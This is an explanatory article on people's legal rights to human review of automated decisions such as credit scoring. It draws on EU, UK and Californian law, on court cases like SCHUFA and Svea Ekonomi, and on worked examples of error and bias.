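# The right to human review of automated decisions, and when removing humans reduces error and bias

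## What an automated decision is and where a human can come in

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines, from data about that person. Lenders, welfare offices, employers and police forces use software this way. A growing body of law entitles people to have a human review such a decision, make it in the software's place, or take some part in it. According to Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights*, France passed the earliest such law in 1978, which barred decision-makers from relying on automated profiling alone for certain judgements about people's conduct. Critics of these laws argue that where software is more accurate than people, letting a human change its output adds mistakes and unequal treatment.

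The software need not be artificial intelligence. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also counts systems that run on fixed, hand-written rules. Some of the most consequential systems are of this kind.

### A refused loan

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes the decision from start to finish.

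The lender checked its own records and the credit register for missed payments and found none. It did not ask about his income or look into it. An outside scoring service then calculated a score from his age, sex, mother tongue and rural place of residence. The service had used population statistics to work out what share of each group had a bad credit history, and it gave fewer points to members of groups where bad records were more common. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. His score fell below the lender's minimum, so the lender refused him. He would have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

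Most automated decisions follow a two-part rule, which Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) describe in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*. A model uses data about a person to estimate the probability *p* of some future event, such as default on a loan. The decision-maker then compares *p* with a threshold, lending if *p* is at or below it and refusing if *p* is above it. The threshold depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain and lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender earns €10 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €90 on one that the customer does not. Lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*) × 10 is greater than *p* × 90, or when *p* is below 0.1. A lender can find those two amounts in its accounts, but someone at a welfare office has to decide how many improper payments are as bad as one family left without money.

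Often one firm computes the score and another acts on it. In an Austrian case that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

The Finnish applicant asked for reasons. Svea Ekonomi first answered that it owed him none, and then that the score rested on statistics. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to a tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal ruled that the lender had discriminated and ordered it to stop, with a fine of €100,000 if it did not. Separately, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman examined another customer's complaint about the same lender. That office concluded that the online credit service made automated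 decisions under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and took no account of the applicant's finances, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). Lawyers call such a decision, in which no human takes a meaningful part, a solely automated decision.

### Four places for a human

People shaped the Finnish decision indirectly, by choosing the variables and the minimum score. A human could also have been involved at other points between those choices and the tribunal, and German consumer lending shows how. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) maps the lending process using a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts, about half of them employees of lenders.

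A human can set the rules. In the German banks management decides which facts count and how much, and IT staff write those decisions into the system. The people who do this affect every application and see none of them. (The rules are simple ones, with no machine learning, although staff who use the system tend to call it AI.)

A human can make the decision after seeing a score. The bank's system combines its own rating of the customer with a score from a credit agency and shows the front-desk advisor a traffic light. Green means that the advisor should generally approve the application, and red means that the advisor should reject it. Yellow means that the case is unclear, and the advisor passes the file to a risk analyst, who looks at additional criteria and decides largely independently of the recommendation. Staff may also override the system's recommendation. One advisor told interviewers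 about a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance payment and would draw his pension in ten months. The payment easily covered those months, but the software treated him as having no income and would always reject the application. Another banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that a colleague processed entirely by hand.

A human can approve or block a decision that software has reached before it takes effect. This differs from using software to help make a decision, because an advisor with a score on the screen still has to reach a conclusion, while an approver can let decisions through by doing very little. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference exact by classifying arrangements according to what the person's answer can change. In trivial monitoring, the person can only answer "proceed" or "halt". In endpoint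 action, the machine does its part and then hands over a real choice. In involved interaction, the machine and the human pass the work back and forth. For example, a route planner can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start. The EDPS regards checking live decisions as the most consequential kind of oversight, because the person can still prevent the harm.

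Finally, a human can review a decision on appeal, after it has taken effect. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that EU rules on copyright and on online platforms let software make the initial decision about a user's post, with qualified staff coming in only afterwards. Review on appeal corrects mistakes in one direction only, because an applicant whom a bank turned down may complain, but a borrower who got a loan that the bank should have refused has no reason to.

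At every stage after the rules are set, the human sees what the system passes on. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of content moderators on social networks. Before a moderator opens a post, software has already selected which posts look suspect and which of those to delete without human review.

Engineers and lawyers have shorthand terms for these arrangements. Chiodo and colleagues define a human as *in the loop* when the system's operation includes a human's action, *on the loop* when a human supervises and intervenes only if necessary, and *out of the loop* when the system runs without direct human intervention. People are *in command* when they determine how the system works at a high level, which corresponds to setting the rules. The German advisors are in the loop, while Svea Ekonomi's system for online applicants had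 no human in it.

Others define "in the loop" differently. Züger and colleagues report that the European Commission has taken it to mean human intervention in every decision cycle, which the Commission thought neither possible nor desirable. Züger and colleagues themselves use a wider definition that includes people who influence a system at any stage of its life. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) object that counting programmers and designers makes it hard to draw any useful line, and they keep the term for humans with real discretion over particular cases. Their definition is more useful for judging a right to human review, since under the wider one even the Finnish system had humans in the loop.

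### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision*, an analysis of proposals from around the world, distinguishes a right to contest an automated decision before a human, a right to opt out of automated decision-making in advance, and a right to exclude machines from particular kinds of decision.

Under a right to contest, the software decides first and a human can review the decision afterwards. In an example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making (2025)*, a bank's website turns down a loan, and the customer can phone the bank and have a person reconsider. With an opt-out, the person asks for a human before the software decides, which requires knowing that software is about to decide. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of a 2022 blueprint for AI policy, recommends both. It says people should be able to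 choose a human alternative where appropriate, and should also have a human to appeal to when a system fails or makes an error.

A ban on automated decisions applies whether or not anyone asks for a human. Canada comes close to one. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* explains that a Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision in federal systems at the two highest impact levels, though software may still advise that human. The French law of 1978 likewise forbade only sole reliance on the machine. A complete ban would also have to prevent the human from seeing the software's score.

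Legislators do not always make clear which form they have enacted. The GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain solely automated decisions. Shany reads this as an opt-out, while *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* says it is generally assumed to be a prohibition in principle.

None of the three, in the usual versions, lets a person challenge the rules themselves, which were the problem in the Finnish case. A clerk who took a phone call from the rejected applicant might have asked about his income and granted the credit, but the next rural Finnish-speaking man would have received the same low score. The tribunal's order, based on discrimination law, stopped the method.

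### When is a decision human?

Each form of the right assumes that people can tell a human decision from an automated one, but often they cannot. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". It may be partly due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. But officers who thought hard about each case and found the tool sensible would also have followed it frequently. To tell careful agreement from automatic acceptance, one needs to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong.

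The German interviews contain the same ambiguity. A credit risk manager insisted that "people make the decisions", which is a fair description of yellow cases. It is much less clear what the person adds when the light is green and the advisor is generally supposed to approve. Statutes try to settle such cases with a test of whether the human involvement was meaningful, that is, whether somebody really considered the case and could have decided otherwise.

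Outsiders have an even harder time telling what part a human plays. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. They use "skeuomorphic humanity" for a process that looks human but is controlled by software, and "faux automation" for one that looks automatic while a person does the work out of sight. Either way, the person affected loses a fair chance to contest the decision. For example, someone who believes that a human has already considered the case is unlikely to ask for one. Organisations also have an interest in appearing to keep a human in the loop. *Humanwashing (2026)* observes that AI developers commonly promise a human in the loop as protection against system error, but that academic papers, sales material and working systems rarely make clear how the human is to provide that protection.

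### Error, bias and inconsistency

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A *wrongful refusal* denies someone who qualifies, and a *wrongful grant* approves someone who does not. For a benefit, "qualifies" means that the claimant meets the legal conditions. For a loan, it means that the borrower would repay. Nobody knows this when the decision is made, and after a refusal nobody ever finds out. The tribunal found that Svea Ekonomi had discriminated, but whether its refusal was wrongful in this sense is unknown. A stricter threshold refuses more people who would have repaid but grants fewer loans that go bad.

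*Bias* is a systematic difference between groups. People measure it in at least three ways: by comparing error rates, by comparing outcome rates (the share of each group that gets a yes), or by checking whether similar cases are treated the same regardless of group. These measures can give different results. For example, a lender might score applicants from two groups of 100 as either high or low. In both groups, three in four high scorers and one in four low scorers would repay. The lender approves every high scorer and rejects every low scorer.

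| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers (all granted) | 80 | 40 |
| Low scorers (all refused) | 20 | 60 |
| Wrongful refusals | 5 of 65 who would repay (8%) | 15 of 45 who would repay (33%) |
| Wrongful grants | 20 of 35 who would default (57%) | 10 of 55 who would default (18%) |
| All errors | 25 | 25 |

Applicants with the same score always get the same decision, so the rule treats similar cases alike. Its overall error rate is also the same for both groups, at 25 per hundred. But Group A gets loans at twice the rate of Group B, and a reliable borrower in Group B is about four times as likely to be refused as one in Group A.

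Suppose the lender equalizes the outcome rates by granting 60 loans in each group. It has to turn away 20 high scorers in Group A and accept 20 low scorers in Group B. A low scorer's chance of a loan then depends on the group, and errors rise from 25 to 35 in each group. Anyone who accuses software, or the person checking it, of bias therefore needs to say which measure they are using. The Finnish lender failed on the measure of treating similar cases alike, because changing only the applicant's sex or language changed the decision.

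*Inconsistency*, unlike bias, means that similar cases come out differently depending on who decides, or when, without any group regularly doing worse. Suppose one loan officer approves 70 of every 100 applications and a colleague approves 50, each treats all groups alike, and chance determines who gets which officer. For at least 20 applicants in every 100, the result depends on which officer they get, which Clyde calls "the lottery of which human reviewer one gets". One person can also be inconsistent over time. Chiodo and colleagues cite research in which radiologists' judgements of prostate images grew more pessimistic later in the day. Software that applies a fixed rule to the same data does not vary in this way, but it can still be biased. Svea Ekonomi's software, for example, would have refused the same man every time he applied.

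Lawmakers have tended to insist most on human involvement where the stakes are highest. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds this puzzling because she sees significant evidence that automation works well in those fields, including health care and transport. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, wrote that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right. When a human can change automated decisions, do wrongful refusals, wrongful grants and differences between groups increase or decrease? If the human makes the decisions worse, are there other reasons good enough to keep one?

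## The right to human review in European Union and United Kingdom law

France's 1978 law barred judges from relying on an automated profile of a person when assessing that person's conduct. Officials and private firms could rely on one, as long as it was not the only basis for their decision. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them.

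The EU extended the idea to all its members in 1995, in Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive. The article covered decisions that significantly affected a person and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. In a 1992 memorandum on the draft, the European Commission had warned that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. This is an early description of automation bias, but it is a strange justification for Article 15, which applied only when no human decision-maker took part. A bank could avoid the article by involving an employee who might defer to the computer in just this way.

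The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 keeps the basic rule but no longer requires that the processing evaluate personal characteristics. Police and prosecutors fall under a separate directive from 2016. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

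### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice settled the disagreement over whether this is an opt-out or a ban. It held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person never objects.

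The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published guidelines saying that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

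In the German banks from the first section, a yellow light clearly passes this test, because it sends the file to a risk analyst. A red light is harder to classify. The advisor has the authority to override it, but an advisor who turns away every red applicant without opening the file has no influence on the result. Article 22 could therefore apply to one advisor's rejections but not another's, even at the same bank with the same software and job descriptions.

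Courts have disagreed about this even on the same facts. Uber closed the accounts of several drivers whom it suspected of fraud, and they argued that software had dismissed them. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's claim that a specialist team had made the decisions. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what expertise the employees had or shown that anyone had spoken to the drivers.

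Legal effects are easier to recognise. The guidelines mention losing a social benefit, being refused citizenship and having a contract cancelled. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of "similarly" significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Advertising usually does not qualify, though the guidelines make an exception for cases such as repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

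Nothing in this wording limits Article 22 to unfavourable decisions. An automatic loan approval has legal effects too, so the ban covers it.

### The exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception matters most to lenders, but the word "necessary" in it is difficult to interpret. Under the guidelines, automation is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method exists. They suggest that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might qualify, because it may have no practical way to find suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications. A lender that receives forty applications a day would struggle to justify automation on the same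 grounds.

An organisation might instead argue that if its software makes fewer mistakes than its staff, a clerk is not an equally effective alternative and automation is therefore necessary. Article 22 does not mention accuracy, so the critics' case against human review has no obvious place in the law except in the meaning of "necessary".

National laws that authorise automated decisions also limit them. Germany lets an authority issue a fully automated administrative decision only where a statute allows it and the authority has no discretion. France relaxed its 1978 rule for administrative decisions in 2018. Its Constitutional Council accepted the change, but ruled that an authority cannot rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

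Consent is the least useful exception for a business that offers no alternative to automated decisions, because the GDPR requires that people be free to refuse. An applicant who can get a loan only by agreeing to automated scoring has little freedom to refuse. When a decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, Article 22(4) narrows all three exceptions by also requiring either explicit consent to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

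Where the exception is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) still gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must itself lay down suitable safeguards. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request and cannot charge a fee for an ordinary one. The fine for breaking Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

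These rights work best when the person knows something that the software does not. One sentence from the German husband with the severance payment, for example, would have corrected the software's mistake. Under the guidelines, a reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person provides. Neither the guidelines nor the GDPR requires the organisation to check whether its reviewers' changes are improvements.

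The Court of Justice considered the reviewer's work in more detail in a 2022 case about air passenger data. EU rules let national authorities compare passengers' booking data with databases and risk criteria to find people involved in terrorism or serious crime, and an official has to check each match. The Court noted that at least five out of six people the systems flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches when checked. It told member states to give officials clear criteria so that they treat similar cases alike, and said that authorities should, where relevant, prefer the official's result to the computer's.

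Because so many matches were false, human checks spared many people unjustified attention. An official who only checks matches can still make the mistake of clearing a real suspect, and cannot find suspects the system missed.

### When a score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) concerned a credit agency that calculated a score and a bank that acted on it. Article 22 can look easy to avoid in this arrangement, because the agency can say that it only supplies information and the bank can say that its staff decide.

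A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that any decision had been the bank's. She complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA. She challenged that decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

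The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

The Court's main reason was that any other reading would leave a gap in applicants' protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duties on the company that has the information. SCHUFA would therefore need one of the three exceptions for its scoring, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that the German statute on credit scores met the requirements for one.

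It is unclear how much a bank must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 out of 100 low scorers presumably does, but one that refuses 70 of them after looking at their income might not. The simplest way for banks and agencies to keep scoring out of Article 22 is to give bank staff more freedom to depart from the score, and critics of human review want to remove that discretion. The Court did not have to decide whether staff use it well.

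Much the same logic applies outside credit, for example to a firm that scores job applicants or prospective tenants for clients who nearly always follow the score.

### What counts as an explanation

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know how it was made. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and organisations and their critics argued for years about what that meant. The Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The case concerned the phone contract mentioned in the first section, for about €10 a month.

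The Court held that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

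Under that approach, the lender in the Finnish case would have told the applicant that he would have got the credit with the same record but a different sex or mother tongue. He could have taken that explanation straight to the tribunal. Instead, the lender told him that the score rested on statistics, which gave him nothing to contest.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court said that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. It rejected an Austrian rule that excluded access in principle whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

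This kind of explanation shows which facts affected the score, but not whether they should have. Someone who learns that a higher income would have produced a different score can check that the income on file is correct. To show that the model gives income too much weight, they would need data about other people, which Article 15 does not provide.

### The AI Act: duties on providers and deployers

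The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, approaches human review by placing duties on the companies that develop AI systems, which it calls providers, and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. These duties apply whether or not anyone complains, and the person affected by a decision cannot use them to demand a human reviewer. They are not limited to solely automated decisions, so they also cover systems that only advise a human.

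The strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, decide on public benefits, or carry out certain tasks in policing, migration and the courts. Simple software may fall outside the Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The German lending systems with no machine learning could therefore be outside it, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing, however simple.

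Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, more than thirty years after the Commission raised the concern in 1992.

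People who are aware of a bias can still be affected by it, and the Act does not require anyone to measure whether they are. Article 15 requires providers to state how accurate the system is, but no equivalent rule requires deployers to report how accurate its decisions are after a person has had the chance to change them. Later sections describe experiments on how people behave when they review automated decisions.

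Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer mistakes if it relies on the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker wrongly confirms 10 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about 1 in 100. If the second checker goes along with the first, both will confirm about 10. Real checkers are likely to fall in between, since they look at the same two pictures and may well make the same mistake. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 5 out of 100 true matches, and their mistakes are independent,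 the pair will reject nearly 10. Lawmakers allowed an exception for police, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also tell people when it uses one of the listed high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them.

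The individual's main right is in Article 86. Someone adversely affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human made the final decision, so it covers people whom Article 22 leaves out. For example, if a bank advisor properly considered a customer's file and then followed the AI's recommendation, the customer could ask for an explanation under Article 86 but could not insist on review by a second person under Article 22.

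The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, was weaker than the final law in several places. It already contained the rules on automation bias and double checks, but it did not require deployers to choose competent overseers, and it gave affected people no right to an explanation. It was stricter in one respect, because it required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, while the final law requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The original standard was probably impossible to meet for complex machine learning systems.

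The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026. It came into force on 27 July. The rules now start in December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 is the main source of the right to human review in the EU.

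### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The delay was one part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. Another part, also proposed by the Commission in November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 as a permission, so that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be" solely automated, but only in the three situations the GDPR already lists.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that a prohibition with exceptions would become a permission with conditions. Logically, both allow the same decisions, but the change could matter in court because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and the Commission's version would remove the express right.

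The bigger change in the Commission's text was to let a company treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi warned that automation could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might become a formality.

The first half of that warning seems right, because a lender with forty applications a day would no longer have to explain why its staff could not handle them. The second half is less certain. The Commission left the safeguards in Article 22(3) unchanged, so a rejected applicant could still demand human intervention. For contracts, a ban with narrow exceptions would become something close to a right to contest. A human would then come in mainly after an applicant objected, and wrongful grants, which applicants would have no reason to contest, would go uncorrected.

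The member states resisted at first. In February 2026 the Council's presidency circulated a draft that would have dropped the Commission's change and kept the ban, according to the article *Datenschutz-Reform* on the German news site netzpolitik.org, which published the draft. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

By April the presidency had partly reversed its position. It kept the prohibition with its exceptions, but added a clarification in recital 38, a numbered paragraph in the preamble. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the draft, says that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if solely automated processing is not the only way to make it. The version of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), says more directly that a company is not prevented from automating a decision just because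 a human could also make it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should pick the least intrusive. A lender would thus have to compare automated methods with each other, but not with a human decision-maker.

The Council's drafts therefore kept the ban in form but weakened it on the point that matters most to lenders. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but they guide courts when a word in an article is ambiguous, and "necessary" is very ambiguous.

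A June version kept the May wording of the recital and the amendment to Article 22, according to the table of changes in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Many member states complained that the package had no impact assessment, according to the same note. Lawmakers therefore had no official estimate of how many more decisions companies would automate, or how that would affect the number of mistakes. Germany and seven other countries then asked for more time, and the Council took the item off its agenda at the end of June, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Czech industry association AAVIT.

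The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) covers the definition of personal data, biometric checks and AI training, but does not mention automated decisions. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and it had none by 25 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). In the meantime, the 2018 wording of Article 22 remains the law.

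### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. They go further than the Commission's proposal because, for most decisions, they drop the three exceptions.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a test that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts. Anyone deciding whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A decision is "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, as under the old law.

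Article 22B still bans automating significant decisions that use sensitive data, except with explicit consent or for certain decisions that serve a substantial public interest. It also bans automating a significant decision if the organisation processes the data on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new category that covers purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. Otherwise, an organisation can automate a significant decision on any other legal ground for using personal data, including its own ordinary business interests.

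In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government make regulations defining which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant. Such regulations could settle the case of the advisor and the red light for the whole country, either way.

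A British lender could run the same online system as the Finnish one without showing that automation was necessary or asking for consent. It would have to tell the rejected applicant that the decision was automated and offer him a human review. Equality law would still forbid it from giving men fewer points than women. If the problem were an ordinary mistake, such as a missing payment record, correcting it would depend on whether he asked for a review and whether the reviewer examined his case properly. The same is true in the EU whenever an exception applies, but in the UK it is now the normal arrangement.

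The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. It is therefore unclear whether a British credit agency makes a "decision" when it sends a bank a score. If the courts hold that it does not, a bank could keep its own process outside the new articles by having an employee consider each score, and the applicant would have no right to a review by either company.

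Whether the UK safeguards apply now depends on whether the human reviewer's role is real or nominal. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the new articles. Under its earlier guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers have to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

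The second condition is needed because, when a system is accurate, agreement rates barely distinguish careful review from automatic approval. If it is right in 98 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98 times, and a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would agree 100 times. In a month with 50 cases, the two would differ by one decision on average. The regulator also advises organisations to record how often reviewers reject the system's output and why. The reasons are more informative than the rate, because a reviewer who disagrees often may be catching the system's mistakes or adding new ones.

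## Opt-out and appeal rights in the United States and other countries

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22 of the GDPR. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but it does not give applicants a right to have a person review the decision. Some states go further, but they differ on how much software must influence a decision before a right applies and on whether people can opt out of automated decisions in advance. The main obligations in two of the broadest state laws, California's and Colorado's, begin on 1 January 2027.

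### California: the decisions and the human

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) include final rules on automated decisionmaking technology. These rules apply when a business uses the technology for a "significant decision", meaning one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, healthcare, or employment and contract work. Employment decisions include hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal and the allocation of work to employees. Advertising does not count as a significant decision.

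The list covers less than it appears to. The rules apply only to businesses, so they don't cover government welfare offices. The privacy act also exempts many medical records and data that federal financial privacy law already covers. A Californian in the Finnish credit applicant's position would therefore probably have no rights under these rules, although lending comes first on the list. The rules don't cover insurance claims either, because the state's insurance code governs that data. In practice, the rules matter most for workers, job applicants, students and tenants.

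Software counts as automated decisionmaking technology only if it replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. The second phrase sounds like a matter of degree, but the rules define it as using the software's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's part in the decision counts as human involvement if that person

- knows how to interpret and use the output,
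- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This test is close to the one European regulators developed in guidelines, but California's is in the binding text. An employer has no duties under this part of the rules if its manager reads the software's ranking of job applicants, goes through their CVs and then chooses, even if the manager picks the top name every time. The employer does have duties if the manager forwards the top name without opening a CV, but an applicant cannot see which of these happened.

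### The opt-out and what can replace it

A business covered by the rules must tell people about the software no later than when it collects their data for that purpose. The notice must name the specific decision, explain how the business uses the software's output, and explain how it would decide the case of someone who opts out. The rules suggest that the explanation of how the output is used could include the role of any person who takes part without meeting the test, so a company may end up telling applicants about a reviewer whose role is only nominal.

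The business must offer at least two ways of opting out, and a cookie banner does not count as one. If a person opts out before the software has processed their data, the business may not start processing it. If they opt out later, the business must stop within 15 business days and pass the request on to its contractors. It cannot retaliate, and it must normally wait a year before asking the person to reconsider. The rules do not specify whether a manager who takes over the case may still consider the software's score as one piece of evidence.

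People have to decide whether to opt out before they know the result, which affects who opts out. In a hypothetical example, software wrongly rejects 5 in 100 qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 5 in 100 unqualified ones, while a manager makes each error 10 times in 100. Opting out would then double a qualified applicant's risk of rejection and an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance.

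Most businesses will be able to avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, and must examine it and consider whatever the person submits. Appealing must be easy and take few steps. This exception applies to every kind of significant decision, and the business chooses whether to offer the opt-out or the appeal.

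Under two further exceptions, a business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal. One covers hiring and admission to an educational programme, if the business uses the software solely to assess how well the person would perform. The other covers software used solely to allocate work or set pay. In both cases the software must work for the business's purpose and must not "unlawfully discriminate based upon protected characteristics". In US employment law, unlawful discrimination can include an unjustified gap in outcome rates between groups, as well as different treatment of similar people.

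These exceptions favor the critics of human review in a way that Article 22 does not, because a person can lose the right to human review if the software is good enough. But the rules do not define "works", set a level of accuracy, or require the software to do better than the managers it replaces. A hiring tool could qualify even if it rejects more good candidates than a manager would, and the employer is the first to judge whether it qualifies.

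Neither exception covers dismissal. If a ride-hailing company in California let software close drivers' accounts, as the Amsterdam appeal court found Uber had in effect done, it would have to offer drivers either an opt-out or an appeal.

### How the Californian rules narrowed

The CPPA's first formal draft, *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), went much further by also covering software that "substantially facilitates" a human's decision, meaning that the person uses the output as a key factor. It could have applied to the manager who reads the ranking and then the CVs.

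| | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Makes the decision, replaces the human, or is a key factor for the human | Replaces the human, or leaves no real human involvement |
| Decisions covered | Also insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods such as groceries and fuel | These are gone |
| Other uses covered | Systematic monitoring of workers, students and public places; behavioural advertising; training certain systems | None in this part of the rules |
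| Hiring and work-allocation exceptions | The software must be necessary, and the business must have evaluated it for accuracy and discrimination | The software must work and not discriminate unlawfully |
| Reviewer on appeal | Must understand the decision and its consequences for the person | Must know how to interpret and use the software's output |
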